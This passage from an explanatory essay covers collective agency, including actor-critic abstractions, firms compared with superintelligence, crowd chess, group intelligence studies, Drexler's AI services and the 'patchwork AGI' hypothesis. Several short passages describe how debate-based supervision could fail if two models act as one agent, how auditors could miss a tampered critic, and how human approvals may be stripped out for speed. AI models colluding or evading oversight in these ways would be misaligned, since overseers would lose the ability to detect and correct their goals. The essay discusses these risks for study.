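- action 1: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66

The actor therefore chooses action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. In both cases the pair does what a single reward-seeking agent would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of these probabilities, and that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part model.

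This resolves a puzzle about incentives. An existing method for inferring incentives from such diagrams suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, yet the program as a whole acts as if it had one. Earlier researchers had drawn the single-agent diagram as a possible alternative but gave no argument for it.

The result depends on a critic that predicts well. If someone sabotaged the critic, the actor would pursue whatever the critic wrongly rated highly, and the pair would no longer behave like a reward-seeker. The single-agent model cannot represent this change because it does not include the critic. An auditor could miss the goal of the whole program by inspecting only the actor, or by trusting the single-agent model after somebody had tampered with the critic.

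Agents with the same goal don't automatically form a collective agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, both receive 1 if they both choose 0, and neither receives anything if their choices differ. Once both have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so modelling the pair as a single agent gives a false prediction. If each agent correctly assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, they reach 1 and 1, and the single-agent model is valid. Whether agents with a common goal amount to one agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other. This may matter particularly for AI agents, which can meet copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters.

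### Ruling out a collective agent

People who deploy many AI agents might want an assurance that no collective agent will emerge. Jørgensen and his co-authors prove a first result of this kind. They consider a strong abstraction in which one decision-maker, S*, stands for a group of parts, and show that S* is not a non-trivial agent under two assumptions. The first is that the summary of S*'s immediate inputs loses no information, so different detailed inputs never look the same in the simple model. The second is that every part in the group follows a rule that stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

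The proof compares any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each results from some change in the detailed model. The parts follow fixed rules, so they respond to any given input in the same way after either change. The summary loses nothing about the inputs, so the summarised behaviour is also the same. The simple model must agree with the detailed one, so S* behaves identically in both contexts. S* therefore cannot be a non-trivial agent, which would have to behave differently in at least two contexts.

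The purchasing office shows why the first assumption is needed. Suppose its models and clerk all follow fixed rules, including the 4 per cent limit on price changes. If the summary records that an order arrived but leaves out the price, the office will seem to become stricter when a supplier starts charging much more, as though it had changed its policy to protect its budget. Including the price makes it clear that the office applied the same rule throughout.

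The second assumption limits the result's use for AI safety. Companies use AI agents largely because they adjust to circumstances, and the proposition does not cover a group of agents that revise their policies in response to each other. Such a group is not necessarily a collective agent, but this proof cannot rule it out. The paper suggests that stronger results of the same kind would be useful for some proposals for supervising AI, in which two models argue so that a judge can spot the weaknesses in each other's arguments. The method could fail if the two models were in effect one agent with an aim of its own.

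### Countries that vote on pollution

The paper also measures how well the single-agent description fits groups that decide by voting. Its simulation has 1,000 citizens in five countries. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total, and they differ in how much they care about each. The experimenters then weaken citizens' preferences for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculate how much each country pollutes once the votes have settled.

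The simple model replaces each country with one agent whose preferences have the same mathematical form as its citizens'. A neural network is trained on 1,000 changes to citizens' preferences to translate their new preferences into their country's. The test is to predict pollution after 500 changes not used in training. The baseline always predicts the pollution level from before the change.

| Voting rule | Error of single-agent model | Error of baseline | Improvement |
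|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The errors are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be truthful, and the country chooses the option that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has the same form as one citizen's utility, so each country was expected to act exactly like a single agent. The small error in the first row is mainly a check that the method works.

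The median vote is more informative, because the simple model could have failed to fit it. But the simulated citizens' preferences all came from the same fairly narrow ranges, so the median voter in a country of a few hundred may have been close to the average one. A country split into two hostile camps would be a harder test of the model.

Under the third rule, each country picks one citizen at random and follows that person's wishes. The single-agent model then does worse than assuming that nothing ever changes. This is consistent with the idea that such a country has no stable goals of its own, even though the person in charge at any moment has clear goals. But it could also mean that the country has a stable goal that the neural network failed to learn. The whole exercise is meant as an illustration and a proof of concept, and it favors simplicity over realism.

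### What behaviour leaves open

Jørgensen and his co-authors acknowledge that rational, goal-driven behaviour may not be all there is to agency. Many philosophers require more, for example that the members of a group have some understanding of one another as collaborators. The behavioural test also does little to locate a goal. List's conditions require states that encode beliefs and goals, and in a firm one can point to the accounts and the plan. The causal paper allows that we might intuitively see a collective agent in a school of fish avoiding a predator, or even in a market whose buyers and sellers want opposite things. If a single-agent model predicted the market well enough, the market would pass the test, even though no document or person in it contained the goal.

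This difference matters in practice to anyone who wants to change a group's behaviour. A supervisor can read and amend a written plan, but to change a goal that exists only in how the parts respond to one another, the supervisor would have to change the parts or the connections between them.

Several utility functions can also fit the same behaviour, so the test may predict what a group does without revealing which goal it is pursuing. The models describe groups whose policies have settled into an equilibrium, so they do not naturally cover agents that are still learning, which may cycle without ever settling.

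Recent experiments with language models show how easily a group-level pattern can be mistaken for a goal. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a naming game played by populations of AI agents. Each round pairs agents at random, each agent picks a word from a shared pool, and both earn a reward if their words match. The agents see only their own recent rounds, and nobody tells them that they belong to a group. Over many rounds a population can converge on one word, sometimes one that the agents disfavour when asked individually. Larger populations were more predictable for every model and pair of words tested, but the population size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand.

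Such a population's convergence on a word doesn't show that it prefers the word, because the agents were rewarded for matching, and a convention can spread through pairwise matching without a common plan. By List's conditions, the population looks more like the crowd in the station, since nothing in the set-up gives it a shared record of its situation or a goal beyond its members' own. To find out whether it was pursuing the word, an experimenter would have to put an obstacle in the way, perhaps by rewarding matches on another word more, and see whether the population found some other way to keep the first one. If it simply switched to the word with the higher reward, the agents' individual incentives would be enough to explain the change.

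### List on AI swarms

In an October 2026 interview with Matija Franklin, a Google DeepMind researcher who had also worked on *Distributional AGI Safety*, List repeats his three conditions and says that "only suitably organized collectives" can meet them (Franklin and Rachman 2026, *Q&A*). He also says that groups such as the Roman Catholic Church were arguably the first artificial agents, and that AI agents are a new instance.

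Franklin asked whether that year's incidents, in which AI systems had behaved in complex and worrying ways, were early signs of group agency, or whether the systems were still collections of individual agents. List called the developments scary for society and intellectually fascinating, but did not at first answer yes or no. He turned to how pooling many people's judgments can improve on those of the individuals. One of his examples is a 1990s study by Nicholas Miller, who invented an "aggregate student" that answered each question on multiple-choice exams with the real students' most common answer. On average, it did much better than they did, as one would expect from Condorcet's jury theorem.

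The aggregate student scores well, which is evidence for the capability claim, but it does not want to pass and would not study harder if the exam became more difficult. A swarm of AI agents could give better answers than its members in the same way without being a group agent.

Some swarms are much more organised than that. If a coordinating model keeps a shared file of the agents' findings, maintains a list of remaining tasks and sends out agents with tools to do them, the swarm has a plausible counterpart to each of List's three conditions. But its goal may simply be the one that a user typed in and every member received, so the swarm could be a group agent without supporting the claim that groups have goals which none of their parts has. The naming-game populations, by contrast, reach an outcome that the individual agents disfavour, but there is no sign that anything is pursuing it. The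 collective agent that worries Jørgensen and his co-authors would need both a goal that its members lack and the ability to change course when someone blocks it.

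## Are firms and states already superintelligent?

A well-run firm can meet List's conditions for agency and do things that none of its employees could do alone. Some writers therefore say that superintelligence (intelligence that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks) has existed for centuries in the form of firms and states. They disagree about what this implies for AI.

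### One comparison, several morals

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, sorts people who compare corporations to superintelligent AI by the lesson they draw. Some say corporations pursue profit rather than the good of humanity, so they are already the misaligned superintelligence that AI researchers fear, and society should restrain them or break them up. Others say corporations have made people much richer with fairly minor side effects, so AI is nothing to worry about. A third group thinks society controls corporations well enough to learn from them how to control AI. The reassuring lessons are harder to draw from states, some of which have enslaved and killed millions of people.

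In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* in December 2025, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research says that superintelligence already exists in "corporations, democracies, religions, cultures", which can all do things that individuals cannot. He thinks engineers are wrong to build AI as something separate from people, because it then lacks the feedback that would keep it stable and has no useful place in production. He points to Kaizen, a system from post-war Japan in which factory workers received selected information about the wider production process and used it to improve their own step. He also stresses common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they learn that the others see it too only when a child laughs.

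This may be good advice whether or not a car factory is superintelligent, but Weyl sets a low bar for superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. Hardly anyone would call their clinic superintelligent, so the example supports only the much weaker capability claim.

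Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, rejects both the reassuring and the alarming lesson people draw from comparing firms with superintelligent machines. If firms differ from a superintelligent machine in ways that affect the danger, their record is poor evidence that the machine would be safe. Someone who says that corporations are the real danger still has to show that such machines are harmless or unlikely.

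### Speed, numbers and depth

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

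Firms are closer to collective superintelligence than to any other form of it. AISafety.info, an introductory guide to the field, gives the example of designing every part of a smartphone, which engineers can do by dividing the work into tasks small enough for one person. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered Einstein's theory of general relativity.

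No present-day firm or state is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. A collective superintelligence must perform at a level that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, and present-day firms and states are among the current systems. Bad behaviour would not disqualify them, however. In *Superintelligence*, a page of notes on Bostrom's book, Pollock quotes Bostrom's remark that intelligent systems can be "neither inherently good nor reliably wise".

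There is also disagreement about how broad the ability has to be. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts an organisation's computers as part of it and concludes that many organisations already exceed human intelligence. The post quotes an objection from the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser, that an organisation may be better than people at digging oil wells but is not usually the best at composing music or proving theorems. It replies that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count. That test is too weak, because a calculator would also pass it by being better than anyone at arithmetic, the only skill relevant to its purpose.

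Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* proposes a stricter standard, instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can never find a better way to its goal than the one it takes. A modern chess program is roughly efficient relative to even a grandmaster, who should assume that a strange-looking move by the program is a good one. Firms clearly fail this standard, since a company's share price often rises when it drops a policy that investors had recognised as a mistake for years. The article adds that if firms were efficient in this sense, a customer could get the best nuclear plant humans can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

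AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, answers that efficiency is relative, and that history may still offer useful cases of people trying to constrain an institution that later outsmarted them. This use of the comparison is reasonable even if firms are not superintelligent.

### The world against one chess player

Chess is a useful test because a crowd cannot easily divide up the work of choosing a move. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely regarded as the world's best player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four young experts recommended moves, and the crowd played whichever move got the most votes. Each side made about one move every two days. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game.

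The crowd owed much of its strength to one of the four experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, she collected the best ideas from the players' forum and from stronger players, and published them as a tree of possible moves and replies. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, at which point the game was a draw with best play. On move 54 they followed her again and chose a losing move, although the other three experts had all suggested moves that would have kept the draw.

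Later crowds had mixed results. Paul recounts in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024. In 2025 more than 143,000 people with five coaches held Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, to a draw. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd came within 700 votes of giving away a piece for nothing on move five.

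Most of the people who voted could not come close to drawing with Carlsen on their own, but the best individual players can. None of these games cleanly compared many human minds with one. Kasparov sometimes consulted two colleagues, and the crowd he faced relied heavily on chess software.

According to Arbital, how far a company can outperform its best employee depends on how well the work can be divided. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its strongest Go player to compete, but probably could not have played much better than that person. Boeing, however, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Arbital's view is that corporate strategy is more like Go than airliner design, which would explain why companies often act less cleverly than their cleverest employee.

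### Groups in the laboratory

AI Impacts surveyed experiments that compared groups with individuals, and found that groups usually did better. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four solved puzzles more often than people working alone, and when someone made a wrong suggestion, another member was usually the one who rejected it. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at composing them. In a 1952 study of a game like twenty questions, Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

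Some of a group's advantage over an individual requires no cooperation. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of four people solves it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, even if they sit in separate rooms. A fair test of a cooperating group of four therefore compares it with four people working separately, or with the best of the four.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley et al. (2010) asked whether groups have a similar factor.

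In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments, planning a shopping trip and typing. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which the team called c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18 per cent. Each group then played draughts against a computer. Draughts scores had a correlation of 0.52 with c and 0.18 with the members' average intelligence. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results. Groups scored higher on c if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

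The samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. With 40 groups, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.14 to 0.47, so average intelligence might have mattered a good deal.

Other researchers have since disputed whether c exists. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the early data and argued that they did not support a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. By late 2019, Woolley and her collaborators had found the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had at least partly failed. Her collaborators later combined 22 of their own studies, covering 1,356 groups, and again found c. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object that this analysis left out other researchers' published studies, most of which had conflicting results. In their own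 test of 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one.

The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 105 pairs of people problems with a single right answer. They did find one factor, but its correlation with the members' individual intelligence was 0.65, far higher than in Woolley's studies. Part of the difference is probably because individuals and pairs took two versions of the same reasoning test. Pairs may also depend less on good conversation than larger groups do. Even so, members' intelligence seems to matter more when a group is solving a logic puzzle than when it is negotiating.

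Even if Woolley is right about c, a high score would not show that a group is superintelligent. The score only compares groups with other groups, so a group could have the highest score without outperforming its best member on any task.

### Keeping the best of many ideas

Miles offers a simple model of how much a firm gains from numbers. Each person proposes one idea, whose quality is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The firm keeps the best. If m(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected quality of the firm's idea is

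E(n) = 100 + 20 · m(n)

| People | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

The first hundred people add 50 points, and the next nine hundred add only 15. One person would have an idea that scores 165 or higher about once in 1,700 attempts. The firm has such ideas reliably, but each is one that a single person could have had. The points measure only how rare an idea is, so the last 15 could still be very valuable.

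Miles thinks the model overestimates firms because it assumes that they can tell which idea is best. If managers' ratings instead have a correlation of r with true quality, and their errors are also normally distributed, the expected quality of the idea they choose is 100 + 20 · r · m(n). When r is 0.5, the idea chosen from a thousand suggestions has an expected quality of about 132, hardly better than one chosen from ten suggestions with perfect judgment.

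The managers may also reject the best ideas because they do not understand them. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose decisive move, the 37th, looked like a mistake to a commentator at first. Miles thinks a company of human Go players would have rejected that move if a colleague had suggested it. Anyone can tell that a rocket design was bad after the rocket explodes, but finding the flaw in the blueprints takes much the same skill as designing a good rocket.

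The model also underestimates firms, because it assumes that each idea comes fully formed from one person. Miles accepts that specialists can combine their skills to design a better rocket than any one engineer could, but he says this makes a firm's intelligence unusually broad rather than unusually high. A reader of AISafety.info's article goes further, suggesting that clever enough organisation could make many ordinary minds work like one greater mind. Krush's tree of moves is a modest example of ideas improving as they pass between people. Because the model leaves out this process, it cannot be used to estimate how far the process could go.

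Firms also react slowly. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to complete one task. A thousand clerks can add a long list of numbers much faster than one clerk, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of what makes corporations controllable, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

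### A firm staffed by fast copies

Miles assumed for simplicity that corporations do not use AI. If a firm uses AI models for most of its work and can run as many copies as it can pay for, some of these limits weaken and others may get worse.

The limit on speed weakens most, although any step that still needs a person will hold up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 of which people spend on approvals. If AI does the other 90 hours of work a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours, which is about nine times faster. To go much faster, the firm would have to cut back the approvals.

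Extra copies may add fewer ideas than extra people would, because copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. If any two workers' ideas have correlation ρ, the expected best idea is worth 100 + 20 · √(1 − ρ) · m(n). With a correlation of 0.9, the expected best idea from a thousand copies is worth about 121, roughly the same as from four independent people. Different instructions or a mixture of models could lower the correlation. A better model would help more directly, since one whose typical idea scored 150 would match the best of a hundred people in a single attempt. The ceiling Miles describes therefore depends more on how good the members are than on how many there are, which counts in favour of the model-level view.

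Recognising good ideas remains difficult wherever people make the final choice. The difficulty largely disappears where a computer can check the answer, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. In other cases the copies could judge one another's ideas, but they may overlook the same flaws.

Arbital also describes restraints that have little to do with intelligence. Corporations consist of people, who have their own interests and would mostly refuse to take part in a plan to kill everyone. Directors can go to prison for what their company does. Each firm also faces governments, trading partners and rivals whose members think as fast as its own. These outsiders would restrain a firm of AI copies in the same way only if they had comparable AI. Whether the copies would refuse to take part in such a plan would depend on their dispositions, and copies of a single model might all refuse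 or all comply.

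## Could general intelligence appear first in a network of weaker AI systems?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks that people do. Some researchers think it could appear first in a network of AI systems that each fall short of it. Tomašev and colleagues call this patchwork AGI. Such a network would differ from a firm that runs thousands of copies of one excellent model, because the firm owes most of its ability to that model. If these researchers are right, a laboratory could test every model it releases, find that none is general, and miss the arrival of AGI.

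### Drexler's AI services

In 2019, much of the writing on superintelligence was about a single rational agent that rewrites its own program, becoming more intelligent and so better at rewriting it. The engineer Eric Drexler thought this had little to do with how people build AI. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI systems as products of research and development that provide services, each by performing some task. In one of his examples, a translation program might draw on wide knowledge of the world and outperform every human translator, but its task would still end once it had translated the text.

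One of the services would be to develop new ones. On this account, general intelligence is the whole collection's ability to produce whatever skill somebody asks for, and no single program has to have it.

Drexler treats self-improvement in the same way. AI research consists of tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, and AI can take over more and more of them. Better tools speed up the research, which produces better tools. People and programs in a laboratory carry out this loop together, and no program needs to modify itself. Drexler calls this process the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth in AI ability. He also argues that people could guide and monitor the research from outside the central loop without slowing it much.

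He therefore accepts a strong version of the capability claim but resists the agency claim. He argues that a system of services need not maximise any utility function, even if every service is a rational agent. A standard example from voting theory shows why. Suppose three services vote on designs A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. The system then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores for the designs could produce those choices, because A would have to score higher than itself.

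The example shows that a system of agents can lack a coherent goal, but many such systems have one, as the actor and critic did. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. He also warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and could directly empower malicious users.

### How a patchwork could become general

Tomašev and his co-authors, who cite Drexler as a forerunner, begin by noting that AI models have uneven abilities. A model may reason like a doctoral student about one problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. They also say that most models have a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. If different agents have different gaps in ability, a network of them might have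 very few.

Agents differ in their training, tools and scaffolds. A scaffold for tax work, for example, might make an agent follow an accountant's procedure at every step, which would help with tax returns but hinder almost all other tasks.

The paper's main example is a financial report that no single agent could produce. Agent A receives the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

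But the agents, like those in the purchasing office, are limited partly by what they can access. A general model with a search engine and permission to run code might write the whole report.

A network also needs a way to pass work around. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. They suggest that the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. The network will stay sparse if agents remain hard to connect, but if connecting them becomes almost effortless, it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

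General capability might build up slowly as agents add skills. It might also arrive suddenly, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator (the agent that assigns tasks). Tomašev and colleagues think it could even emerge without an orchestrator, because agents might find each other through directories and buy the skills they lack.

The network could also hire people, but that could make the idea trivial, since people can supply any human skill the machines lack. The paper therefore counts such a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, only if the AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, while people do only narrow specialist or physical jobs. The purchasing office would not qualify, because the company decides what the office is for.

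### Why buy ten cheap agents?

Tomašev and colleagues also make an economic argument. The most advanced models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a specialist agent charges $1 per task and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a general model charges $10 and always succeeds. A business that tries the specialist first, and pays for the general model only when the specialist fails, spends on average

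1 + 0.1 × 10 = $2 per task

The network saves 80 per cent, provided that detecting the specialist's failures is cheap. That is a good reason to build it, but it relies on a general model for the hardest tenth of the work, so it is not a patchwork of agents that each fall short of general intelligence. The argument from cost explains why people might keep using networks after a general model arrives, but it gives much less reason to think that a network would become general first.

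The savings may also shrink. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. If prices followed, the $10 task would cost about 63 cents after two years. Specialists would get cheaper too, but the difference in price would become too small for many customers to care about.

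### Recognising a patchwork AGI

Nobody would launch a patchwork AGI as a company launches a model, so Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate, and look for stable, busy clusters that might act as the core of a larger intelligence.

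The clusters seem the weakest of these signs, because a payment service and its regular customers would also form a cluster. Comparing the network with its individual members gives better evidence, but only if the strongest member is given the same tools, permissions and computing time as the whole group. If that member succeeds alone, the group's success is not evidence of patchwork AGI.

### Were earlier leaps in intelligence social?

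Evans and colleagues give a historical reason to expect the next leap in intelligence to come from a network. Primate intelligence, they write, grew with the size of social groups rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored this shared intelligence in institutions that could plan over longer periods than any of their members. They describe language models, trained on what all these people wrote, as the latest stage. They also find a kind of society inside single models, whose reasoning can resemble a debate. They expect billions of people and still more AI agents to work in shifting combinations, in which an agent facing a hard problem might start copies of itself, give them parts of the work and merge the results.

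They say that none of the earlier leaps was an upgrade to individual brains. Their first example fits this claim badly, because the social brain hypothesis, which they cite for it, links larger groups to larger brains. Living together may therefore have favoured cleverer individuals. Language and writing are better examples because they spread far too quickly for human brains to have changed much.

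That difference in speed is also the main weakness of the analogy with AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish improving an AI's design, which they compare to genetic evolution, from accumulating reusable knowledge, as human cultures do, and from dividing work among specialists. Human genes changed slowly, so most of humanity's recent progress came from culture and cooperation. Einstein, for example, could not have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming. But developers can alter an AI's design quickly and precisely, and Genewein and colleagues say this could matter much more for AI than it did for humans. If so, culture and cooperation may account for less of AI's progress than of ours.

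Their report does include a collective route among four ways AI might get from AGI to superintelligence, which it describes informally as being more capable than large organisations of humans. On this route, AGI agents work in groups, such as fully automated corporations. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Alternatively, agents could coordinate through prices in a market, with no one in charge. In both cases, however, the members are already general. The report therefore supports the idea that groups of AGIs could become superintelligent, which could be true even if the first AGI is a single model.

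### The case for one integrated agent

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply to Drexler published on Thinking Complete, Richard Ngo agrees with much of the services model. He thinks AI services could replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do.

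He objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He gives the example of writing his own reply, for which he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and often revise that impression as he wrote. He cannot see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the reply.

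Ngo allows that an AGI could have modules inside it, but he thinks systems that learn their own structure in training will outcompete systems whose modules people must design, or at least understand. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be one, and the label would give us no reason to worry less about the whole. He also points out that people use the same faculties for most of their tasks. A legal service and an engineering service would both need to read, plan and pick up new ideas quickly, so building those abilities once would probably be more efficient.

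The orchestrator may be the biggest problem for the patchwork hypothesis. Ngo argues that combining services to do unfamiliar tasks would require a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. In the financial report example, agent A only has to follow a familiar routine. The better it became at dividing up problems it had never seen, the closer it would come to being a general agent with three assistants. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the orchestrator's job among several services too. Ngo and Drexler would then disagree about whether those services could perform as well as a single planner, which is an empirical question.

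In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against the related proposal that AI should only give information and leave people to act on it, as a map program suggests routes to a driver. He argues that a human supervisor slows a trading system, just as approvals slow a firm of AI copies, so the supervised system will lose to a rival without a supervisor. He also argues that being able to choose actions makes a system better at thinking, because it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a question. For example, AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

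Branwen's argument applies less strongly to Drexler's model than to AI that can only give advice, because Drexler allows services to be agents if their tasks are bounded. One service could choose the training data for another, which would give the network much of the benefit that Branwen describes. Branwen's point about speed is harder to answer, because it gives companies a reason to remove the people between one service and the next. In Ngo's example, a company has little use for its chief executive once they can no longer improve on one AI's advice or another AI's implementation of it. The services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. So even if general capability appeared first in a network, its services might not remain loosely connected for long.

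### When training replaces the scaffold

Programmers often supply by hand what a model cannot yet do. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had a research product that used several copies of its model Claude. The prompts defined separate roles, such as searching and checking citations, and fixed how many agents to start for a given task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that such arrangements will not last. Users used to add "let's think step by step" to get better answers from language models, until developers trained models to reason that way unprompted. Developers can likewise train a model to decide how many copies to start, how to divide the work between them and how to settle conflicts.

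Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, still expects systems of many agents to become more common. The source of the skill in organising them would change. If one model plans the work, fills every role and resolves disputes, much of what looks like an organisation's intelligence comes from training that model.

Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, because the specialists are one general model with different prompts. These groups often gain more from working in parallel than from combining different skills. It remains an open question whether groups of similar models can benefit from specialisation the way human teams do.

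Drexler wrote when developers still trained most models for a single task. Since then, companies have moved towards training one very large model and adapting it to many uses. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a specialist from scratch, $1 billion to train a general model, and $1 million to adapt the general model to each task. Adaptation saves $9 million per task, so the general model is cheaper overall for more than 111 tasks. An economy has many more tasks than that, so even a market full of specialised products may depend on a few general models.

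Participants in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 forum discussion, disagreed about whether this refutes Drexler. One argued that copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4 share their memories and most of their values, so if they ever acted together they would be closer to one agent than to a society. Another replied that a copy's values depend partly on its prompt, and that GPT-4 was still a bounded service with no long-term plans. They disagreed partly because the first was describing how alike the copies are and the second whether they coordinate. Identical copies could still get in each other's way, as happened when the two agents both settled on the worse of two options.

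In a later essay on what he calls the open agency model, Drexler says he is describing roles and relationships, not the systems that fill the roles. Planning, carrying out the plan and auditing the result should stay separate, but division of labour "does not imply division of competence". One general model could therefore fill every role. This makes his position much easier to reconcile with how AI has developed, and also distinguishes it from the patchwork hypothesis, because such a network need not contain any weak systems.

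### The evidence from late 2026

The patchwork hypothesis looked more plausible when the most capable models could do only a few hours of work. By late 2026, a single general model often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has tracked the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

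This does not refute the hypothesis, which never depended only on short time horizons. Software is one field among many, and a day's work is much less than what a company does in a year. A model that works for a day also needs a scaffold, so the system that succeeds is still larger than the model. Some of the achievements that Genewein and colleagues list come from groups, such as several agents that propose new uses for existing drugs and compare them in tournaments. But under the patchwork hypothesis, the network will become general while its members are not, and its members have been getting more general very quickly, so specialists are no longer needed for the gaps that new models fill.

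Drexler's claim about self-improvement has held up better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up research at the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the performance of released and unreleased models and data on computing, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

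If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the laboratory would be moving at about 1.2 without AI. These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

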